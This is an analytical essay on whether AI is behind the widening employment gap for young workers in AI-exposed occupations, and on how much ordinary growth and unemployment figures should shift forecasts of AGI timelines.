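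But the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT came out. The first 13 points were lost over about two years and five months, or 5.4 points a year, and the next 17 over about three years and seven months, or 4.7 points a year. AI may have replaced the pandemic as the cause as the pandemic's effect faded, but it would be something of a coincidence for both to produce nearly the same rate of decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses government records and finds a sharper break in hiring at ChatGPT's release, along with some shifts that date from the pandemic.

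The dashboard's explanation of its method cites a February 2026 update in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. Earlier declines were probably not due to AI, since few employers could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within months. AI is therefore unlikely to be responsible for the whole 19%.

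### How much the result depends on the method

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) first became famous for a figure of 16%, not 19%. Its November 2025 version led with this relative decline in employment, estimated after controlling for shocks to individual firms. The method compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a bank loses money and stops all hiring, both groups shrink, and the method does not attribute the decline to AI.

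This firm-level estimate has become less reliable. In the first version, from August 2025, young workers' employment had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 10% in the second most exposed, relative to the least exposed. In 2026 the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles. With newer data and the same rules for which firms to include, the decline is about 5% in the most exposed fifth, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.26), and 12% in the second. With looser rules, the declines are 7% and 11%, both statistically significant.

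The estimate for the most exposed occupations roughly halved in a year when the simple gap widened. If exposure is the cause, it is also odd that the second most exposed fifth lost more than the most exposed fifth. The exposure scores date from GPT-4 and may misrank some occupations, which could explain this result but is also a reason to trust the measure less.

The August 2026 revision leads with the simple gap, which needs fewer choices about method but does not account for problems at particular firms. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the sensitivity of the results "raises legitimate questions" about AI's role and about whether the results apply to the wider economy. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP data.

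*AI and jobs, again*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, makes a more general objection. In any three-year period, some group of workers will do worse than the rest, and an economist who looks at enough groups will find it. The post questions whether anyone would have predicted that AI would bring a hiring boom for middle-aged customer service representatives. It also calls it suspicious that wage growth did not slow even in the most exposed jobs.

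The data since July 2025 are good evidence against the first objection, that the pattern arose by chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already chosen their age group and published their result, and the gap then widened from 15% to 19%, when a chance pattern would more likely have shrunk. The new data do not rule out causes other than AI, because a lasting problem with graduate jobs would also have widened the gap. The objection about wages is weaker, because employers rarely cut salaries and can save money faster by not hiring.

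### Evidence from firms that adopt AI

Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger examine whether the firms that stopped hiring juniors were the ones using AI, which a comparison of occupations can't show. They use résumé data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025, and count a firm as an adopter when it advertises for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. According to the summary of their results in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), junior employment fell sharply at adopters compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in exposed occupations, and adverts for junior jobs increasingly left out tasks AI can do.

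The last finding is useful because it concerns the content of the jobs as well as their number. High interest rates might lead a firm to advertise fewer junior posts, but would not obviously lead it to remove summarising and data entry from the remaining posts. Slower hiring explains most of the decline in junior employment, as in the ADP data.

However, a firm that hires an AI specialist may already be planning to cut costs or rely on a smaller, more senior staff, so its junior hiring might have fallen anyway. The method also misses firms that buy AI tools without advertising for anyone to install them, so some supposed non-adopters are probably heavy users. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern as in the ADP data, but no link between a firm's employment changes and whether it encouraged staff to use AI.

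Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler offer the strongest evidence for the remote-work explanation. They used online professional profiles and job adverts to measure the share of new hires who were junior. This share fell in occupations exposed to AI, but once they controlled for remote work, AI exposure no longer explained the fall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP data and found the opposite. After allowing for remote work, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.5 percentage points between 2019 and 2025 for each standard deviation of AI exposure, while remote work had no negative effect. But 2019 may have been an unusually good year, since by the same measure the junior share was 0.6 points lower in 2018. Measured from 2018, the fall would be about 0.9 points.

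Lambert and Schindler define junior by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by the worker's age. A 45-year-old who retrains as a programmer is junior only by the first definition. Neither result settles the question until someone applies both definitions to the same data. The two causes may also be connected, because firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

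State-level figures fit the AI explanation but have the same problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their workforces use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and least in the states with the lightest use. But states that use Claude heavily probably also have more technology firms and remote work, which could explain some of the difference.

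Together, the studies make it more likely than not that AI has reduced junior hiring in some exposed occupations, but they don't support a precise figure for its share of the gap. Half seems a reasonable guess based on the estimates with and without an adjustment for education, but the true share could be almost none or almost all.

### Extending the gap to May 2030

The gap widened by four percentage points in the eleven months from July 2025 to June 2026. If it kept widening at that rate, it would grow by another 17 points, to roughly 36%, by May 2030, the deadline for Amodei's forecast about half of entry-level jobs.

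This number is very uncertain. Both the 15% and the 19% are rounded, so the true increase could be between three and five points, which would put the gap in May 2030 between 31% and 41%. Using the average rate since November 2022 instead would put it at about 40%. The gap grew by 5.6 points a year over the 32 months it took to reach 15%, and has since grown by about 4.4 points a year. Its growth has not sped up, although AI agents improved greatly in the more recent period. That could mean that firms are slow to adopt agents, or that AI is not the main cause of the gap.

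The monthly figures suggest that the gap will grow more slowly. If employment in exposed jobs kept falling by 4.3% a year, as in June, while employment in less exposed jobs stayed flat, the gap would be about 32% in May 2030. Using July's rate of 3% instead gives about 28%, so one month's data changes the projection by four percentage points. These projections are approximate because the dashboard's exposure groups differ slightly from those behind the 19% figure.

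The share of jobs lost depends on what happens in less exposed occupations as well as on the gap, so even a gap of 36% would not mean that 36% of the jobs had gone. The table shows this for every 100 workers aged 22–25 in November 2022.

| | Young workers in the two most exposed fifths | Change since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 57 | – |
| June 2026 | 51 | −11% |
| May 2030, if less exposed employment keeps growing as it has | 45 | −22% |
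| May 2030, if less exposed employment stops growing | 40 | −30% |
| Half of the November 2022 level | 28–29 | −50% |

On the current path, exposed occupations would lose between a fifth and a third of their young workers by May 2030, Amodei's deadline. That loss would be severe and very visible, but less than half. To reach half, employment of young workers in these occupations would have to fall by about 44% from its June 2026 level, four times the loss of the previous three and a half years.

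The groups don't match Amodei's forecast exactly either. He spoke of entry-level white-collar jobs, while the study groups people by age and includes any occupation with a high AI-exposure score. A 25-year-old with four years' experience may no longer be in an entry-level job. Some young people who would have worked in exposed occupations will have found other work, which widens the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations without adding to the number of people out of a job. ADP's sample also contains few small or new firms, which may be hiring some of the people larger firms turn away.

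Employment in a narrow age group can fall quickly once hiring stops, so it may not follow a steady trend. Suppose a firm hires 100 people aged 22 every year and keeps them all until they turn 26, so it has 400 employees in the age group. It could reduce that number to 200 by mid-2030 without dismissing anyone. It could halve its intake in mid-2026, which would reduce the number by 50 a year, or stop hiring altogether in mid-2028, which would reduce it by 100 a year.

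Amodei's forecast could therefore still come true without mass layoffs, but junior hiring would have to fall well before the deadline. If hiring in exposed occupations is still near its 2026 level in mid-2028, even a complete freeze from then on would barely be enough to fulfil the forecast. With any smaller cut, firms would also have to dismiss existing junior staff.

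## Why unemployment surveys and national registers show less than payroll data

The weak hiring in ADP's records has not produced an obvious rise in unemployment. The US rate was 4.2% in June 2026, with about as many job openings as unemployed people (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). Most of this evidence is compatible with the payroll data because the missing jobs are few compared with the whole workforce, many of the young people who would have filled them seem to have found other work, and a rise of one or two percentage points in unemployment among recent graduates is hard to detect in surveys. But the studies differ on what caused the hiring slowdown and when it began.

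Recent graduates are doing worse than other workers. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York data cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). For decades they were less likely to be unemployed than the average American worker, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*. *The Bottom Rung* also reports that computer science graduates now have one of the highest unemployment rates of any major, close to those for anthropology and art history.

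| Group | Period | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | June 2026 | 4.2% |
| Recent graduates, New York Fed definition | Second quarter of 2026 | 5.6% |
| Graduates aged 22–25 who are not studying | June to August 2026 | 7.3% |

The last two rows differ mainly because of age and season. The New York Fed counts graduates up to age 27, who have had longer to find work, while the 7.3% figure covers only the months when a new class is looking for its first jobs.

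### The summer of 2026

The 7.3% comes from Fairlie and Wu, who used the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22–25 who had left education with a bachelor's as their highest degree. In earlier years, this group's unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the other months, so they compared summers only with other summers.

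They chose 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough firms used AI for graduates to feel the effect. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession, but their unemployment rate stayed within its recent range. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) gives rates of 6.3% for summer 2022 and 7.8% for summer 2024.

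A national slowdown or boom could hide an effect of AI, so Fairlie and Wu also compared recent graduates with graduates aged 30–49 and with young people who have no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group. They also counted the "sidelined unemployed", people who want a job but are not looking for one. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but again they found no significant increase in 2026.

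Finally, they tested whether unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more AI exposure or more scope for remote work. They found some evidence of a link with remote work but no significant link with AI exposure. The two factors are hard to separate in a small sample because most jobs that people can do from home consist of reading, writing and coding that AI does well.

The timing may also have favoured the class of 2026. Many large employers recruit in the autumn before students graduate, so they made some of these hiring decisions in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. *The Capability Transfer* cites surveys by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which employers planned to cut hiring from the class by 2.4% when surveyed in the autumn, but to increase it by 5.6% when surveyed in the spring.

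### The smallest rise the survey could detect

A statistically insignificant result can mean that there was no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one. About two-thirds of the 60,000 households in the monthly sample respond, providing data on about 80,000 people aged 16 and over. Perhaps 1,000 of these people are recent graduates, by Fairlie and Wu's definition, who are working or looking for work.

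Three months of the survey give about 3,000 answers. Many come from the same people, because the survey interviews each household for four months in a row, and repeat answers add less information. The total is probably equivalent to between 1,500 and 3,000 independent answers.

With the same error rates as in the productivity test, but looking for changes in both directions, the smallest rise economists can expect to detect is:

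smallest rise = 2.8 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ answers) × √(1 + 1 ÷ number of earlier summers)

| Independent answers each summer | 95% confidence interval for the 7.3% | Smallest detectable rise from one earlier summer | Smallest detectable rise from the average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 6.0–8.6% | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 3,000 | 6.4–8.2% | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

These limits are approximate, and comparing graduates with another group raises them because that group's rate is also an estimate. The one-point rise since 2022 and the half-point fall since 2024 are both well within the margin of error.

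The payroll data imply a rise in the unemployment rate of about this size or smaller. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 2% between November 2022 and June 2026. If the number of young people had stayed the same and everyone affected had kept looking for work, their unemployment rate would have risen by about two points.

A gradual rise is even harder to detect by comparing 2026 with earlier summers. Suppose AI added nothing to unemployment in summer 2022 and then another half a percentage point each year. By summer 2026 it would be adding 2 points, but the average for 2022–2025 would already include 0.75 points of AI's effect. The 2026 rate would therefore be only 1.25 points above that average, a difference the survey would probably miss.

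Graduates are more likely than other young people to work in exposed occupations, so AI may have affected them more. If the effect on them had been twice as large, the 2026 figure would have been 2.5 points above the average, and Fairlie and Wu would probably have detected it. Their result is therefore good evidence against a large jump in graduate unemployment but weak evidence against the 19% employment gap. Unemployment of 10–20% across the whole workforce, as in Amodei's forecast, would show up clearly in this survey.

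### What happens to people whom firms don't hire

Someone who fails to get a job as a junior programmer may do several things besides looking for another one. Whichever they choose, the programming job is missing from the payroll data, but only some of these choices affect unemployment.

| What the graduate does | Official unemployment rate | Rate including the sidelined unemployed |
|---|---|---|
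| Keeps looking for work | Rises | Rises |
| Stops looking but still wants a job | Does not rise | Rises |
| Goes back to university and stops looking | Does not rise | Does not rise |
| Takes a job in a restaurant | Does not rise | Does not rise |

Including the sidelined unemployed covers the second case but not the third, because Fairlie and Wu left out everyone still in education. A graduate who starts law school because she can't find a job is therefore missing from their sample.

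The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* makes a similar point against people who blame AI for higher graduate unemployment, calling their exclusive focus on the unemployment rate the biggest weakness of their story. The objection applies equally to people who cite a steady rate as proof that AI has done no harm.

Taking other work may be the most common outcome. The New York Fed classed 42% of recent graduates as underemployed in the second quarter, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. But that share has been near 40% for decades, so the level alone is weak evidence of AI's effect.

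Evidence that tracks graduates by major is more useful because it still counts people who end up outside their field. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores each major by the AI exposure of the occupations its graduates usually entered before AI tools became widespread. A computer science graduate who now works in a shop therefore still counts as highly exposed.

New graduates in the most exposed majors were about 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and their earnings were 13% lower, according to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption*. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes the market for some computing graduates as being as tough as in a major recession.

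These losses are consistent with Fairlie and Wu's result. If a fifth of all graduates come from the most exposed majors, a 5-point fall in their employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by only 1 point, which is too little for the household survey to detect.

Findings by college major are less clear evidence about AI, because computing graduates would also be hurt if the technology industry cut back after its pandemic hiring. Hill (2026) concludes in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that research by major strengthens the case for AI's role but does not rule out this explanation.

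### Comparisons between occupations

Using recent Bureau of Labor Statistics data, McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no larger rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often hand over to Claude than among other workers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, similarly reports that unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI is rising, but no faster than in the least exposed.

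McCrory's conclusion contradicts his chief executive's warnings, so company loyalty probably does not explain it. But his method misses the people most likely to be affected. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation. One who waited tables at university counts as an unemployed waiter, which would raise unemployment in an occupation with low exposure. McCrory's result is therefore good evidence only that experienced workers are not losing exposed jobs in large numbers, and the payroll data show the same. He acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had slowed over the past year.

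The Yale Budget Lab, whose work Tawil links to as evidence against a large effect on jobs, measures how much the mix of occupations has changed. Its measure is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If a workforce of half clerks and half nurses became 45% clerks and 55% nurses, the measure would be 5%. In its first analysis, from October 2025, the lab found that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more since ChatGPT's release than over a similar period after 1996, when the internet was spreading. Some of the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

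The change in the ADP data would barely move this measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the share of young workers in the sample who were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell from 57% to 52%. People aged 22–25 are about 8% of the workforce, so a 5-point shift among them changes the national mix by 0.4 points. The lab's result is evidence against widespread upheaval, but it isn't enough to tell whether firms are hiring fewer juniors.

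The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes two further arguments against blaming AI. It finds that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. It also finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

The second argument is stronger, because an occupation can grow while hiring fewer young people. A general slowdown probably explains part of the rise. But the payroll data also show a gap in jobs that don't require a degree, such as customer service. Graduates who can't find office work may also compete with non-graduates for jobs in shops and restaurants. In both cases, AI would raise unemployment in the comparison group too, and studies that subtract one group's rise from the other's would understate AI's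 effect.

### Danish and American records

Government registers avoid sampling error because they cover nearly every employee. In late 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. In their first results, published in 2025, AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

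Their more directly relevant finding is that early-career employment fell no more at firms that encouraged staff to use AI than at other firms. If firms were replacing junior staff with chatbots, it should have fallen more at the firms that encouraged chatbot use.

This is some of the best evidence against the AI explanation, but it has limitations. Many Danes used chatbots without encouragement from their employers, so the two groups of firms differed less in AI use than their policies suggest. Firms that adopted AI might have won business from rivals, which would then have hired fewer people. The surveys also took place before AI agents could do much work on their own.

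American administrative records that link workers to employers show a pattern closer to the payroll data. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, who also worked on the study of college majors, uses these records to group jobs by industry and state. It then compares the fifth of groups most exposed to AI with the rest.

In Tucker's data, employment of 22–24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The gap in ADP's data was 15% at about the same time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Tucker's is based on industry and ADP's on occupation, so a young programmer at a hospital would count as exposed only in ADP's. But Tucker's data don't depend on which firms buy payroll services from ADP, so the similar result makes it unlikely that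 the fall is peculiar to ADP's clients.

He found that the hiring rate in the most exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because those industries employed fewer young people. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers and hires 20 a year, a rate of 20%. If it cuts hiring to 15 and its young workforce shrinks to 75, the rate returns to 20%, although the firm still hires five fewer people a year.

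Tucker also estimates that unexpected changes in interest rates up to 2023 could explain as much as a quarter of the relative fall in employment, or about 3 of the 12 points. He does not find that they can explain the sudden drop in hiring.

National survey estimates of the employment gap are smaller than ADP's. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that the difference lies mostly in education, health care and public administration. Part of it comes from the Census Bureau's recent changes to the American Community Survey's population weights, which determine how many people each respondent represents.

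### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 growth trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the actual number as about 31.9 million and the expected number as 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

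The definition of white-collar here is narrow. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) defined the core white-collar sectors as finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. These sectors employ roughly 32 million people, so the November report seems to use much the same definition. That total is less than a third of the 101 million people in cognitive occupations. The definition leaves out a hospital's accountants but includes office cleaners and security guards who work for business services firms.

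The shortfall also depends heavily on the trend. The table shows how the shortfall changes if the trend since the end of 2019 is slightly faster or slower than the report's.

| Annual growth since 2019, compared with the report's trend | Expected jobs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points faster | 34.1 million | 2.2 million |
| The same | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.3 points slower | 32.7 million | 0.8 million |
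| 0.65 points slower | 31.9 million | None |

Growth has good reason to be slower than before 2019, because the baby boomers are retiring and immigration has fallen, leaving employers fewer new workers to choose from. But the 2005–2019 period includes the financial crisis, and a trend starting in 2010 would be steeper and give a larger shortfall.

The AI explanation depends on how much of the shortfall is a correction after the pandemic. White-collar employment was about 32.6 million in April 2023. If the trend grows by about 1% a year, that was about 300,000 above the trend level of roughly 32.3 million. Removing that excess would not explain why employment fell 1.5 million below the trend. Either firms cut back too far, or something else has reduced their need for staff. Higher interest rates are one possibility, as Irwin and Brown note, and AI is another.

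The report says the workers are missing because firms hired fewer people, not because they laid people off. Its evidence from job adverts is consistent with this, though the change is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 30% of an industry's adverts, a drop of this size would reduce their share to between 27.6% and 29.1%.

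Even if AI caused the whole shortfall and all 1.5 million people were looking for work, they would account for only 0.9 percentage points of the unemployment rate. That is a serious loss, but a rise in unemployment from 4.2% to 10% would be more than six times as large.

### Findings that really conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over remote work. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Fairlie and Wu's result weakly supports this. But remote work accounts for little of the gap in the ADP data. Remote work could explain why some graduates are unemployed without explaining why exposed occupations employ fewer of them. The New York Fed and the ADP researchers still disagree,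 however, about whether AI has any effect after accounting for remote work.

The evidence on timing also conflicts. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which suggests another cause. Tucker dates the abrupt drop in hiring to just after the release, but even that is probably too early for AI to be the cause. Deming's timing is evidence against AI having started the decline, though AI could still have prolonged it.

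Studies of pay also disagree. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude to measure exposure. It found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The ADP data show almost the reverse, with fewer young people in exposed jobs but similar trends in base pay.

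The fall they found was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change. This is odd, because if AI were holding down pay in office work, it should have some effect on well-paid programmers and analysts. Low-paid workers had also received unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, so slower growth afterwards may partly be a return to normal. The payroll evidence on pay is more convincing for young office workers, but it covers only those who got the jobs, whereas the 13% fall in earnings among graduates of exposed majors includes people who had to settle for other work.

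## Whether missing signals would count against insider timelines

Late in 2026, junior hiring was weak in occupations exposed to AI, while productivity growth and unemployment looked ordinary. If they still look ordinary in 2029, many people will conclude that the insiders were wrong about AGI. Their argument would go like this:

1. If the insider timeline is right, large economic effects will come before 2030.
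2. Official statistics will show those effects by then.
3. The statistics show no such effects.
4. So the insider timeline is probably wrong.

The argument is strong against an economic forecast and weak against a capability forecast. How strong it is depends on how likely quiet statistics would be if the timeline were right:

chance of quiet statistics = 1 − (chance that large effects come in time × chance that the statistics show them)

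Suppose an insider forecasts AGI by 2028 and says nothing about the economy. Someone might give a 30% chance that AGI would have large effects before 2030, and an 80% chance that the statistics would show them. There would then be a 76% chance that the statistics showed no such effects even if AGI arrived on time. If they are almost certain to show none when AGI is late, the likelihood ratio is about 0.76, which lowers a 50% belief in the timeline only to 43%. If the insider also forecast large effects before 2030, that forecast sets the chance of large effects at 100%. With a 90% chance that the statistics would show them, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and a 50% belief falls to 9%.

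### Whether AGI would transform the economy before 2030

Many people who expect very capable AI soon doubt that it would transform the economy this decade. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that AI capabilities are already exploding, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They think double-digit growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on whatever AI automates, enough buyers and investment, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value, and much faster technological progress because AI automates research.

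If each of the five had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. They probably aren't independent, since fast automation would attract investment, so the true figure would be higher.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He said firms hire skilled immigrants without first spending decades reorganising, and AGI would be easier to bring in because it could read a company's files in minutes and the company could copy any version that worked well. He concluded that people were using slow diffusion to explain what was really a lack of capability. Moll and Imas reject the comparison between AI and a wave of new workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rates the robustness of forecasts of AI's economic impact as "low", partly because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the disciplines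 have reached no consensus. That rating measures agreement among the forecasts, not their accuracy, but it's a good reason not to put the chance of large effects near 0% or 100%.

The date of AGI matters as much as the speed of diffusion. Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, so its effects would appear in 2030 or 2031 if they lagged by a year or two. Moll and Imas report that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, tells people to allow for economic doublings in the 2030s. That forecast is extreme, but ordinary economic statistics in 2029 would not count against it.

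### Whether the statistics would show it in time

Growth of 10% would be too large for revisions or the productivity J-curve to plausibly hide for long, but an extra percentage point of growth could easily go undetected until after 2030.

Some capability forecasts cover periods that end before the relevant data are published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of the beliefs of Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In that summary, unless development slows, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. The first estimate of GDP for the last quarter of 2027 should come out in January 2028, after the forecast period has ended. More detailed figures take longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the 2025 results in its *Total Factor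 Productivity for Major Industries News Release* in November 2026.

AGI could also arrive before AI has changed most of the economy. Many insiders expect AI to automate AI research first, which would happen inside a few companies. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Such a change would barely show up in national statistics, even if it brought AGI much closer.

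Missing signals would therefore do little to settle the disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Suppose such an explosion had an even chance of showing up in data published by early 2029. The probability of seeing no signal would then be 90% on Erdil's view and 75% on Kokotajlo's, taking his figure as 50%. The likelihood ratio is 0.83, so a missing signal would be only weak evidence for Erdil's view.

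GDP may also be a poor measure of disruption. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises productivity while the people it displaces cut their spending. The two effects can offset each other, so GDP could look normal while many people lose their incomes.

### Whether the statistics are really silent

AI investment is enormous, and young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of their peers in other jobs. Total factor productivity (TFP), overall unemployment and GDP growth, however, show no clear effect of AI. Saying that the statistics show nothing is therefore too simple, and anyone who says so should specify which statistics they mean.

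A missing signal in entry-level employment would matter little for most capability forecasts, because they don't predict hiring, but it would matter a lot for Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. The payroll data show a change in the direction he predicted, but it is too small so far to match his forecast and only partly attributable to AI.

### How much ordinary growth should change a forecaster's mind

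*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists for growth forecasts with and without rapid AI progress, which makes a rough calculation possible. Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts into ranges that reflect both the economists' uncertainty and their disagreements. For average growth in 2025–2029, the 10th to 90th percentiles ran from 1.21% to 6.42% if AI progress is rapid, and from 0.73% to 4.56% overall.

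If we treat each range as a bell curve, the curve for rapid progress has a mean of 3.8% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the overall curve has a mean of 2.6% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If growth turns out to be 2.4%, the 2021–2025 average, the relative probability of that result is the height of each curve at 2.4%, which is 0.154 for rapid progress and 0.264 overall.

updated belief = starting belief × (height if progress is rapid ÷ height overall)

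The ratio of the heights is 0.58. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, so their updated probability would be 14% × 0.58, or about 8%. The overall curve includes the cases where progress is rapid, and excluding them gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.55 for rapid against slower progress. The updated probability is still about 8%.

| Average growth, 2025–2029 | Belief in rapid progress, starting from 14% |
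|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7% |
| 2.4% | 8% |
| 3.0% | 10% |
| 3.7% | 13% |
| 4.0% | 15% |
| 5.0% | 30% |

No growth figure would lower the probability of rapid AI progress below about 7%, because the economists thought that even very capable AI could coincide with a weak economy. Growth of 3.7%, the median forecast of AI experts and superforecasters under rapid progress, would leave the probability almost unchanged. High growth could raise it considerably, so this test is better at supporting rapid progress than at ruling it out.

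The economists' pooled range for labour force participation in early 2030 was 53.1–64.4% if progress is rapid and 56.9–65.2% overall. If participation stays at 62%, the same method again lowers 14% to about 8%. Ordinary growth and participation together would lower it to about 5% if they were independent evidence. They aren't, so the right figure is between 5% and 8%.

These numbers are approximate. Real forecasts don't follow a neat bell curve, and for growth above about 6.3%, the formula gives an impossible probability of more than 100%. Pooling also discards the link between each economist's belief in rapid progress and their view of its effects. A late breakthrough could make the rapid scenario correct without affecting growth. And 14% is probably too low a starting point after the autumn's results in mathematics. Someone who starts at 50% and accepts the likelihood ratio of 0.55 would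 end at about 35%.

### The same result for an insider who expects 10% growth

A hypothetical insider is 70% sure that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027 and thinks that, if it does, there is an 80% chance that US growth will reach 10% in 2028 or 2029. An economist puts those two probabilities at 14% and 10%. Both think 10% growth is practically impossible without AGI. In this example, growth then stays near 2.4% in both years.

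| | Insider before | Insider after | Economist before | Economist after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI on time, growth reaches 10% | 56% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| AGI on time, growth stays ordinary | 14% | 32% | 12.6% | 13% |
| AGI late or never | 30% | 68% | 86% | 87% |

The insider's belief in her timeline should fall from 70% to 32%, because ordinary growth was only a fifth as likely if she was right as if she was wrong. The economist's belief should hardly change. Both can be reasonable, since they disagreed beforehand about what AGI would do.

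The calculation also limits how far the insider can explain the missing signals by slow diffusion, meaning that AGI arrived but firms were slow to use it. She gave that outcome only a 14% chance beforehand. Its probability has since risen to 32%, but that is still less than half the probability that AGI is late.

Amodei has come close to this kind of forecast without giving a probability. In February 2026 he said AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, according to Moll and Imas.

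Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, which has an AI division, has given a figure that people can check sooner. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reports that on 18 September he guessed AI would roughly double US growth to about 4% in 2027, "maybe even more". Two days earlier, the median forecast of Federal Reserve officials was 2.4%, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026).

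Musk's forecast is easy to check but is a weak test because it is so close to the Fed's. If forecasts for a single year typically miss by about 1.5 percentage points, growth of exactly 2.4% would give a likelihood ratio of 0.57 for Musk's view against the Fed's, and growth of 4% would give a ratio of about 1.8 in his favour. Either result would be about as informative as growth of 2.4% was in the survey calculation.

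### The year 2026 as a trial

In 2026, people could directly observe both AI's abilities and the state of the economy. AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours, one of hundreds of important mathematical results that Patel describes. AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The economy stayed near its trend. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. In October, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

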